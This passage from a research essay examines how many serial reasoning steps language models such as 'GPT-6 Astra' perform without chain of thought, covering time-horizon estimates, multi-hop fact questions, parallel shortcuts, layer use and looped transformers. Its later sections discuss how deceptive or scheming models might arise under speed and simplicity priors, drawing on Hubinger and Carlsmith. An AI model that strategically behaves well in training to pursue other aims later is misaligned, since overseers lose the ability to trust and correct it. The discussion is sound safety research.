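| Arithmetic | 100 | 100 |
| Chained lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Visual pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
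| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve reliably. On the short-answer benchmarks, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no upper bound. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got a horizon of 19 minutes. Overall, they estimate that the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The trend up to GPT-5.5 had pointed to about 7 minutes by 2028.

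A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* objected to the imaginary benchmarks because Astra might well solve some tasks that take people several hours. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and the data show only that any horizon would be above about 8 minutes. This reading seems safer, given that the interval for GPT-5.5 was already wide, from under one minute to 62 minutes.

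Astra's time horizon also varies widely between benchmarks, which a single number doesn't show. Across the 16 benchmarks that each gave a usable estimate, it ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions. The median was two to three minutes, excluding the benchmarks that Astra had almost completely solved. There seem to be no comparable estimates yet for newer models.

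### Chains of facts

Questions that link several facts give a more direct count of steps. To answer which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model has to recall the year and then use it to find the country. But its training data may have paired "Scarlett Johansson" with "United States" so often that it can guess the answer without the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting entity (here, Scarlett Johansson) and answer might have appeared together in training.

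*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o made-up facts. The models couldn't combine two of these facts without writing out the step between them, but they could sometimes combine one with a real fact. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports similar findings, including that models struggle to combine two facts that appeared in separate paragraphs of the training text.

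A plausible explanation is that a transformer's layers don't share weights. The second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first, so the second fact must be stored in a layer after the first lookup. If a new fact appeared in training only on its own, the model may have stored it in too early a layer. A familiar fact may have been the second step many times in training, so the model could have stored it in later layers too.

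Newer models are better at combining real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. A typical two-fact question asked for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died.

Subramani, who put Astra's limit at roughly four to five steps, wrote new questions that were very unlikely to be in its training data. One group asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one who gave his name to the airport of a certain city, and each version described that city less directly:

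| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each added step lowered Astra's accuracy, as one would expect if it had to make the lookups in order. Subramani thinks the questions Astra struggled with would take people who know the facts less than two minutes. Yet Astra solves many mathematics problems that take people far longer. The number of dependent steps in a minute of human work can therefore vary widely.

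Astra's design may help with such chains. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the model runs some of its layers more than once before producing each token. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If it is true, Astra could use its second pass to look up a fact stored in an early layer, and Subramani suggests this as a reason for the model's success. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, thinks better training methods and data explain most of Astra's improvement.

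### Sums that look like chains

A network can sometimes solve a problem with many steps without taking many steps internally. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer network from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. The network had to give the last value immediately, without writing out the steps.

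When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the network learned to work through them. It solved every chain of up to five steps, the longest in training, as well as 99% of six-step chains and nearly 90% of seven-step chains. Activation patching showed information moving to later positions and higher layers together, one equation after another. When the researchers changed the numbers but kept an intermediate result the same, patching had much less effect after that point, so the network was passing on the result rather than the original numbers. The network failed completely when it could attend only to the current equation, and recovered when it could also attend to the previous one.

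This is good evidence of a sequential method inside a transformer, but the method depended on the fixed order of the equations. The network never had to locate the equation that defined a variable, because the value it needed was always the one it had just computed. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations in training, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%.

The second network's errors suggest that it instead skipped the variables and added the signed numbers, which in the example above gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This shortcut fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because the 6 and the 2 must then change sign. With the equations in order, the second network got 92% of five-step problems right if no variable was subtracted, 20% if one was and 4% if two were. Such subtractions hardly affected the network trained on ordered equations.

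Larger models failed on the same problems. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the equations subtracted a variable. It did better than that on nine-step problems with no such subtractions, so the problems with more steps were easier for it.

Lin and colleagues conclude that language models rely on shortcuts for this kind of reasoning. For GPT-4o and the other large models, the only evidence is a matching pattern of errors, since the patching experiments covered the small networks. An exact parallel shortcut exists when the equations are in order, so the failures don't show that the task needs a sequential method. Each number is added or subtracted depending on how many reversed subtractions come after it, much like the shifts in the three-cups game. These models seem to have learned a brittle version of this shortcut that ignores the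 reversals.

### What the extra layers do

If a model solved longer problems by working through more steps, it should use more of its layers on them. Csordás, Manning and Potts looked for this pattern in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), mainly in Llama 3.1 70B but also in other Llama and Qwen models.

Researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed them a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them little and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, although it still changed the current prediction. When the researchers converted each layer's activations into a prediction, those predictions began to approach the final answer at about the halfway point. The second half therefore seems mostly to refine an answer the first half has prepared.

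To test whether harder problems use more layers, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect:

d = (Σ l · e_l) / (Σ e_l)

Here e_l is the effect of layer l on later computation. The score didn't rise with the number of facts in a question or the difficulty of a mathematics problem. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers.

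These results count against the idea that those models add one layer of work for each step, but they don't rule out every kind of composition. A parallel method needs only one more round to combine twice as many steps, which might barely change an average. The tests also used only 20 examples for each level of difficulty, and the evidence was less clear for two-fact questions than for arithmetic. Models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so training on general text may partly explain why the pretrained models did not. All the pretrained models are much weaker than Astra, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the tests on it.

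### Why more minutes need not mean more steps

Depth has grown much more slowly than the time horizon. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. At one doubling a year, the horizon would have grown about eightfold in the three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. Open models also show little growth in depth, according to Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*. Extra depth alone is therefore unlikely to explain the horizon's growth, though models could have learned to use their layers better.

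Depth may still matter. Among open models, a doubled horizon is associated with about 1.3 times as many layers, but the researchers have little confidence in the exact number because the models also differ in other ways.

Stored knowledge can raise a model's time horizon without extra steps. A person may need minutes to work out something that a model has memorised, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks test factual recall. Better heuristics have the same effect, as when a chess network recognises a good move that a person would have to calculate.

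Doing more work in parallel also helps. When researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model at least 500 extra positions to compute with. In an ordinary transformer, extra positions in the prompt add width and almost no depth, so this gain would come from parallel work. If Astra passes results from its later layers back to earlier ones as it reads, the extra positions could add depth too.

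*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises that possibility and describes a test that comes closer to counting steps. The prompt gives four variables and a long list of updates, such as b = b − d, and the model must immediately state a final value. Recalling facts doesn't help, because the prompt contains every number needed. At first, Astra could handle chains of updates about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could. But on some long chains it seemed to predict the result from statistical regularities, without doing every step. For example, repeated whole-number division makes some results much more likely than others. New versions of the test removed the most obvious regularities by using only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a reversible operation on binary digits. All models did worse, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

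That is the best evidence so far that Astra can link more steps than earlier models. But it measures the length of the problem, which can be greater than the number of sequential steps inside the network. A network can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results the same way, so 64 swaps need only six rounds. Astra's perfect score on up to ten lookups in a row is ambiguous for the same reason, since combining neighbouring lookups would take only four rounds.

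To separate the explanations, researchers would need to lengthen such chains while keeping the facts, operations and number of tokens the same, then find the layer at which each intermediate result appears. They would also need to patch those results to check that the answer depends on them. Li and colleagues distinguished sequential, associative and parallel methods this way in small networks, but doing the same for Astra would require access to activations that only OpenAI has.

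## Whether the findings show a preference for fast computation

Trained transformers often solve long step-by-step tasks in a few parallel rounds, which might suggest that training favours fast methods. Such a preference would matter beyond state tracking. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a bias towards speed would make a trained model less likely to search internally and more likely to rely on heuristics.

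### Search as a cost at run time

Their starting point is that good behaviour requires selecting a good policy from many possible ones, and that either training or the trained model can do the selecting. Training can put its effort into refining heuristics, or into building a model that looks for a good action in each new situation. They measure this effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies that remain. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N situations that each need a completely different policy, and that building a search worth x bits per situation costs f(x) bits. The total for each situation is then

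(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P = 1,000 and a search provides 20 bits per situation but uses 600 of P. With ten situations, heuristics alone provide 100 bits per situation, and adding the search lowers the total to 60. With 100 situations, heuristics alone provide 10 bits per situation, and adding the search raises the total to 24. In this toy model, search helps once there are enough different situations.

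Hubinger and colleagues expect that penalising description length in training would favour search, and that penalising running time would favour heuristics computed in advance, during training. They also conjecture, while calling the idea speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. They expect memory to weaken a time penalty, because a model that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a computation.

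Paul Christiano asked a similar question in *Open question* (2018). He imagined a circuit that predicts well only because good predictions serve some other aim. Such a circuit has to compute whether it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict well. This is hard to prove because the reasoning may be so entangled with the rest of the circuit that no efficient procedure could remove it. Christiano also doubted that the question mattered much in itself, since almost all realistic learning methods have a strong simplicity prior.

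### Whether speed pressure would discourage deception

A deceptive model behaves well in training because this helps it pursue a different aim later. If the fastest solution to a task were never deceptive, developers could try to prevent deception by penalizing computation. Evan Hubinger argued against this hope in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a post from later in 2019.

Some tasks are themselves learning problems, such as classifying an image using labelled examples in the input. For a wide enough range of such tasks, the fastest circuit may be one that searches for a good model and then runs it. Looking for the fastest model would slow the search, so the circuit is likely to run whichever good model is easiest to find, even if that model is deceptive.

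Rohin Shah replied that the fastest circuit would have no reason to learn anything, since it could store a policy for each task and pick the right one. Hubinger answered that a minimal circuit must also be small, which rules out an enormous table, and that a general method should beat stored answers when there are enough different tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any of a huge number of bowl-shaped functions. Shah agreed that a table would fail with unlimited inputs but still expected good direct heuristics to be faster than learning. Another commenter pointed out that the formal proof shows only that if a minimal circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task also has a deceptive minimal circuit. The proof uses no property of deception or search. The argument therefore depends on whether such a set exists, which the proof doesn't address.

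Hubinger returned to the subject in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). The argument there for speed pressure is that a deceptive model needs extra computation, because it has to do the task and also work out that doing it well serves its aim. But a model with memory could work this out once and then look up the conclusion. A strong speed penalty could also ruin generalization. Hubinger's example is a model of balls bouncing in a box, trained on data in which nearly all collisions are between close neighbours. Checking only neighbouring pairs is faster than checking every pair, but it fails once the balls mix. Many transformers also learn methods that cover only the cases common in training. This brittleness is consistent with a speed prior, but also with several other explanations.

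Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* tries to estimate how much extra computation deception would take. In its example, a model with 1,000 layers can perform up to 10,000 serial steps per input and needs ten of them to decide to behave well for strategic reasons, which is about 0.1% of its computation. In return, the model may be able to have a simpler goal, which might save 0.0001% of its parameters. Carlsmith guesses that the extra computation matters more than the saved parameters, but says both effects could be too small to matter given the noise in training. The ten steps are a disadvantage only if the model could have used them to lower its training error, and the same condition applies to the steps that a parallel shortcut saves.

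### From parallel shortcuts to a speed prior

The argument from parallel shortcuts to a bias against search needs four premises:

1. Trained transformers solve long sequential tasks in few sequential steps.
2. They could also have represented a step-by-step solution.
3. Training led to the shallower solution because it was faster.
4. The same bias applies when the alternatives are heuristics and internal search.

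Good evidence supports premise 1, including the probing and patching experiments of Li and colleagues on reorderings. But premise 2 is false in most of the experiments that support premise 1. Li and colleagues used 12 layers for 100 moves, and Liu and colleagues used at most 16 layers for 100 symbols. When L is so far below T, a network that makes one update per layer can't finish the sequence, so the absence of that solution isn't evidence of a preference for fast computation.

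By contrast, the networks that had enough layers did not keep their number of steps to a minimum. The 12-layer network of Lin and colleagues worked through up to five equations in order. The small transformer that solved star graphs seemed to trace the path back one edge at a time. The path-merging networks of Saparov and colleagues often joined smaller sets than they could have, because they had more layers than they needed.

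A more basic problem with premise 3 is that training on a single task doesn't directly reward finishing early, because an ordinary transformer runs every layer on every input and the training loss depends only on its output.

Networks with spare layers seem to use them. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compares trained transformers with a theoretical network that carries out a seven-step computation. Transformers of different depths went through the same progression, stretched over however many layers they had, though a minimum depth was still necessary for good predictions. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained language models, where a deeper model appeared to reach its prediction in smaller steps. Similarity between layers is only indirect evidence about an algorithm, but a strong bias towards finishing early should have left the later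 layers with little to do.

Premise 4 would need separate evidence even if the first three were true, because search isn't always slow. Path-merging explores many branches of a graph in a few layers, and Leela's chess network seems to use information about moves several turns ahead in one forward pass. A bias towards low depth would make models less likely to learn long serial searches, but it wouldn't rule out these faster kinds.

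### Two meanings of "fast"

"Fast" can mean few sequential steps or few total operations, and parallel shortcuts often reduce the first by increasing the second. Following 100 moves of the three cups one at a time takes 100 updates in 100 rounds. An associative scan that finds every intermediate state takes seven rounds but combines moves 573 times. A single-round solution can need far more computation. A network with one hidden layer needs about 28,000 hidden units to combine ten moves of a ten-state counter, according to the formula of Marchetti and colleagues.

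The original speed prior concerns total operations. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) relates it to a measure called Levin complexity:

Kt(x) = min (|p| + log time(p))

The minimum is over programs p that output x, where |p| is the program's length in bits and time(p) is the number of steps it takes. Logarithms are to base 2, so doubling the running time adds as much to the total as one extra bit of length. These programs run one step at a time, so operations that could run in parallel are counted separately. A parallel shortcut is therefore slower by this measure than the step-by-step method. If the two cup-tracking programs were equally long, the scan's total would be about 2.5 bits higher.

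The two meanings have also caused confusion in the debate about deception. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger cites double descent, where networks only just large enough to fit their training data generalize worse than both smaller and larger ones, as evidence against speed priors. A commenter objected that the double descent experiments vary width, which hardly changes the number of sequential steps. Hubinger also notes in the post that language models with quite different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a penalty on depth might barely reduce performance.

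Engineers who care about latency treat total computation and the number of sequential stages separately. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) considers moving work from sequential stages into parallel ones while keeping the total fixed, which can make each update faster on suitable hardware. In an ordinary transformer, though, the developer fixes both quantities by choosing the depth and width before training starts, so gradient descent can't reduce either one by changing the algorithm.

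### How a depth limit can act like a speed prior

The best case for the inference doesn't need a reward for speed. Suppose training favours short programs and is otherwise indifferent between those that fit into L layers. We can write the weight it gives to a program p of length |p| as

w(p) = 2^−|p| if p needs at most L layers, and 0 otherwise

This rule excludes slow programs however short they are. The limit alone excludes a long serial search from a single forward pass, so the 2019 prediction could be right about long searches even if there is no bias towards speed.

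A transformer with a preference for fast computation would tend to learn the quicker of two solutions even when both fit within its depth, whereas a depth limit alone would not favour either. Raising the limit, for example by running the layers repeatedly, would make slower methods available immediately, but a preference would still make the transformer less likely to learn them.

A network can also run short of layers when it has to find a state and then reason from it, the problem Mozer and colleagues described. Finding the state three layers earlier leaves three more layers for the reasoning, which could lower the training error and so indirectly reward speed. Most of the toy tasks don't provide this reward, because the network has nothing left to do after it finds the state, but ordinary text might.

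It is unclear how scarce layers are in practice. The pretrained language models that Csordás and colleagues studied didn't use more of their depth on harder problems, though MoEUT, a model that reuses its layers, showed signs of adapting its depth more to the input. *DepthBench* (2026) suggests that the connections between layers also matter. With roughly the same number of parameters, making the standard design deeper and narrower helped little or even hurt, while two newer designs consistently improved. A network may therefore leave depth unused because of how its layers pass on information.

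### Other reasons for learning a shallow solution

A simplicity bias can easily look like a speed bias in an ordinary transformer. The layers don't share weights, so each repetition of a step needs its own weights. Any pressure towards fewer or smaller weights therefore discourages repeating steps, even if running time doesn't matter.

Two theoretical results show how much this depends on the architecture. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates a measure of the weights in a residual network (one whose layers add their output to their input, as a transformer's do) to the number of gates in a circuit that approximates the same function. Minimizing that measure nearly minimizes the number of gates, which is a limit on total operations, not on depth. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers, where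 repeating a step needs no extra weights. For functions that need long programs, the smallest possible weights approach

‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ∼ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The left side measures the total size of the weights θ in units of their precision δ, and K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Neither side includes running time. Both results describe the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find.

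Several results fit a simplicity bias, including the role of weight decay in the grokking that Nanda and colleagues studied and the link that Zhou and colleagues found between short programs and success on longer inputs. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) also cites evidence that transformers are more biased towards simple functions than LSTMs. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that a bias towards short programs is the only known general explanation for why learning works. In their account, whether a program is short depends on the information the learner already has. They say there is only preliminary evidence that current AI systems approximate this ideal.

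Another possibility is that training can't find the slower solution. Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer on star graphs with two branches. It had enough layers to run a longer procedure than it could learn from answers alone, so a lack of layers didn't cause the failure. Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2019, noting that training by small improvements may never reach a good algorithm if a large part of it has to be in place before it helps.

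Depth thresholds are hard to interpret for the same reason. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports a sharp minimum depth for one of its tasks, but says it is generally unclear whether such jumps reflect what a network can represent or what it can learn. *SMELT* (2026), a study of looped language models, suggests that looped layers may be easier to train because each one gets a training signal from several passes, including passes close to the output. If so, ordinary transformers might lack sequential solutions more because gradient descent has trouble finding them than because training favors fast computation.

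The training data can also affect which method a model learns. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, models with the same 12-layer design learned a step-by-step method from ordered equations but apparently not from shuffled ones. Both took the same amount of computation to run, so a preference for speed can't explain the difference. Lacking the "induction bias" that Ebrahimi and colleagues describe is different from having a bias towards speed, though the two could produce similar failures.

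Finally, some of the variation is due to chance. Small changes to the starting weights determined which sorting method Gatmiry and colleagues' networks learned, and the order of the training data sometimes determined how Li and colleagues' networks tracked reorderings. A bias towards the faster method might still exist, but it would have to be weak enough for details like these to override it.

### Networks with time to spare

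The best direct evidence comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*. They trained looped transformers to give the state after every move, and varied how many loops the networks could use. The networks solved the positions roughly in order, so the researchers could measure speed as the number of new positions solved per loop. These are the median speeds on S4, the reorderings of four objects:

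| Loops available for n moves | Speed needed to finish | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The networks had twice as many loops as moves, so training that favored fast computation could have produced networks that finished early. Instead, the trained networks took about two loops per move. S4 also has a constant-depth solution and an associative scan, but the networks learned neither. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position, errors appeared only at later positions that the network hadn't yet solved, so the measured progress reflects a real computation.

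Retraining gave an even clearer result. Four networks that had learned to solve about 2.4 positions per loop when they had few loops slowed to about 1.2 when retrained with one loop per move. Networks retrained with fewer loops sped up. Parity was a partial exception, because its networks never went much below one position per loop, however many loops they had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network can combine several coin flips at once without added complexity, so slowing down would not make the solution simpler.

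The researchers are careful not to claim that training avoids faster solutions. To show that it does, they would have to find faster solutions that are equally easy to learn, which they didn't try to do. Learning was also unreliable, since only 8 of 22 runs from random weights learned to track A5. Still, the experiment gives good evidence against a strong general preference for speed, at least in small looped networks.

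*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) included an ordinary transformer with more layers than it needed. The prompt listed the links of a 16-node ring in random order, and the network had to name the node a given number of hops from the start. A two-layer block looped 16 times made about one hop per loop in two of the three networks examined. An eight-layer block looped only four times made several hops per loop. In these networks, the number of hops per loop also depended on how many loops were available.

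In a ring of 16 nodes, 12 hops forward reach the same node as four hops back. The network with 16 loops still made all 12 forward hops. A rule that always goes forward is simpler than one that first picks the shorter direction, so this result fits a simplicity bias much better than a speed bias.

The ordinary transformer had 32 layers, and no question needed more than eight hops in the shorter direction. The transformer failed in all five runs at the looped network's usual learning rate, but succeeded in four of five at a lower one. For questions with four hops, a probe at the last position found nothing beyond the start node until layer 26, then found all four nodes by layer 30. Starting so late saved no time, although the rapid progress after that looks like fast computation. Earlier layers may also have been joining links at other positions, which the researchers didn't probe.

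Sesodia and colleagues also trained the 32-layer network to predict the next token from layers 8, 16 and 24 as well as from the last one. This additional signal rewards useful results in earlier layers, so it acts as a mild pressure for speed. In the two runs that succeeded, the computation did move earlier, and the nodes became readable from layer 10 or 16. But these runs also used a higher learning rate than the successful ones without the signal, so they are only weak evidence that the signal caused the shift.

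### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would use a task with several known solutions. For 16 moves of the three cups, a method that makes one move per layer needs about 16 layers, an associative scan four, and the counting solution two. Researchers could train networks with 4 to 32 layers, then use probes and patching to find out which method each one learned. The explanations predict different results:

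| Explanation | In networks with more layers | What else should change the method |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for few steps | The same shallow methods | Very little |
| Depth limit only | Slower methods appear once they fit | A penalty on the depth used |
| Competition for layers | Slower methods appear if nothing depends on the result | A second task that needs the state |
| Simplicity | Slower methods appear mainly if layers share weights | Stronger weight decay |
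| Ease of discovery | Slower methods appear if training can find them | Learning rate, easier examples first, or hints about intermediate steps |
| Chance | A mixture of methods | Starting weights and data order |

A test for a preference for fast computation would have to vary depth and width separately. A comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows why. It used networks with 12 layers in total and different amounts of weight sharing. When all the networks had the same number of parameters, those with three or more separate sets of weights failed to learn A5 in all nine runs, while those with more sharing learned it. But when width stayed the same, so that separate weights added parameters, less sharing gave slightly better results. Researchers who changed sharing and width together could have attributed either result to the wrong cause.

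A penalty on computation also requires a network that can stop early. Some looped models have a halting head, a small component that estimates after each loop whether to stop, and training can penalize every additional loop. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) compares the prediction error of such models with that of a same-size model that runs the same number of loops without a halting head. This comparison can show whether halting saves computation, but prediction error alone can't show whether the penalty changed the algorithm. Ordinary text also has no known sequence of correct intermediate states against which to check the model's steps.

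No published experiment seems to vary depth, width and a computation penalty separately on a task with known intermediate steps. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of loops, and Sesodia and colleagues compared shared with separate layers, but neither group penalized computation. Each of Sesodia and colleagues' main runs took about five and a half hours on Nvidia H200 hardware, so a university laboratory should be able to afford to repeat the task with a halting head and a penalty.
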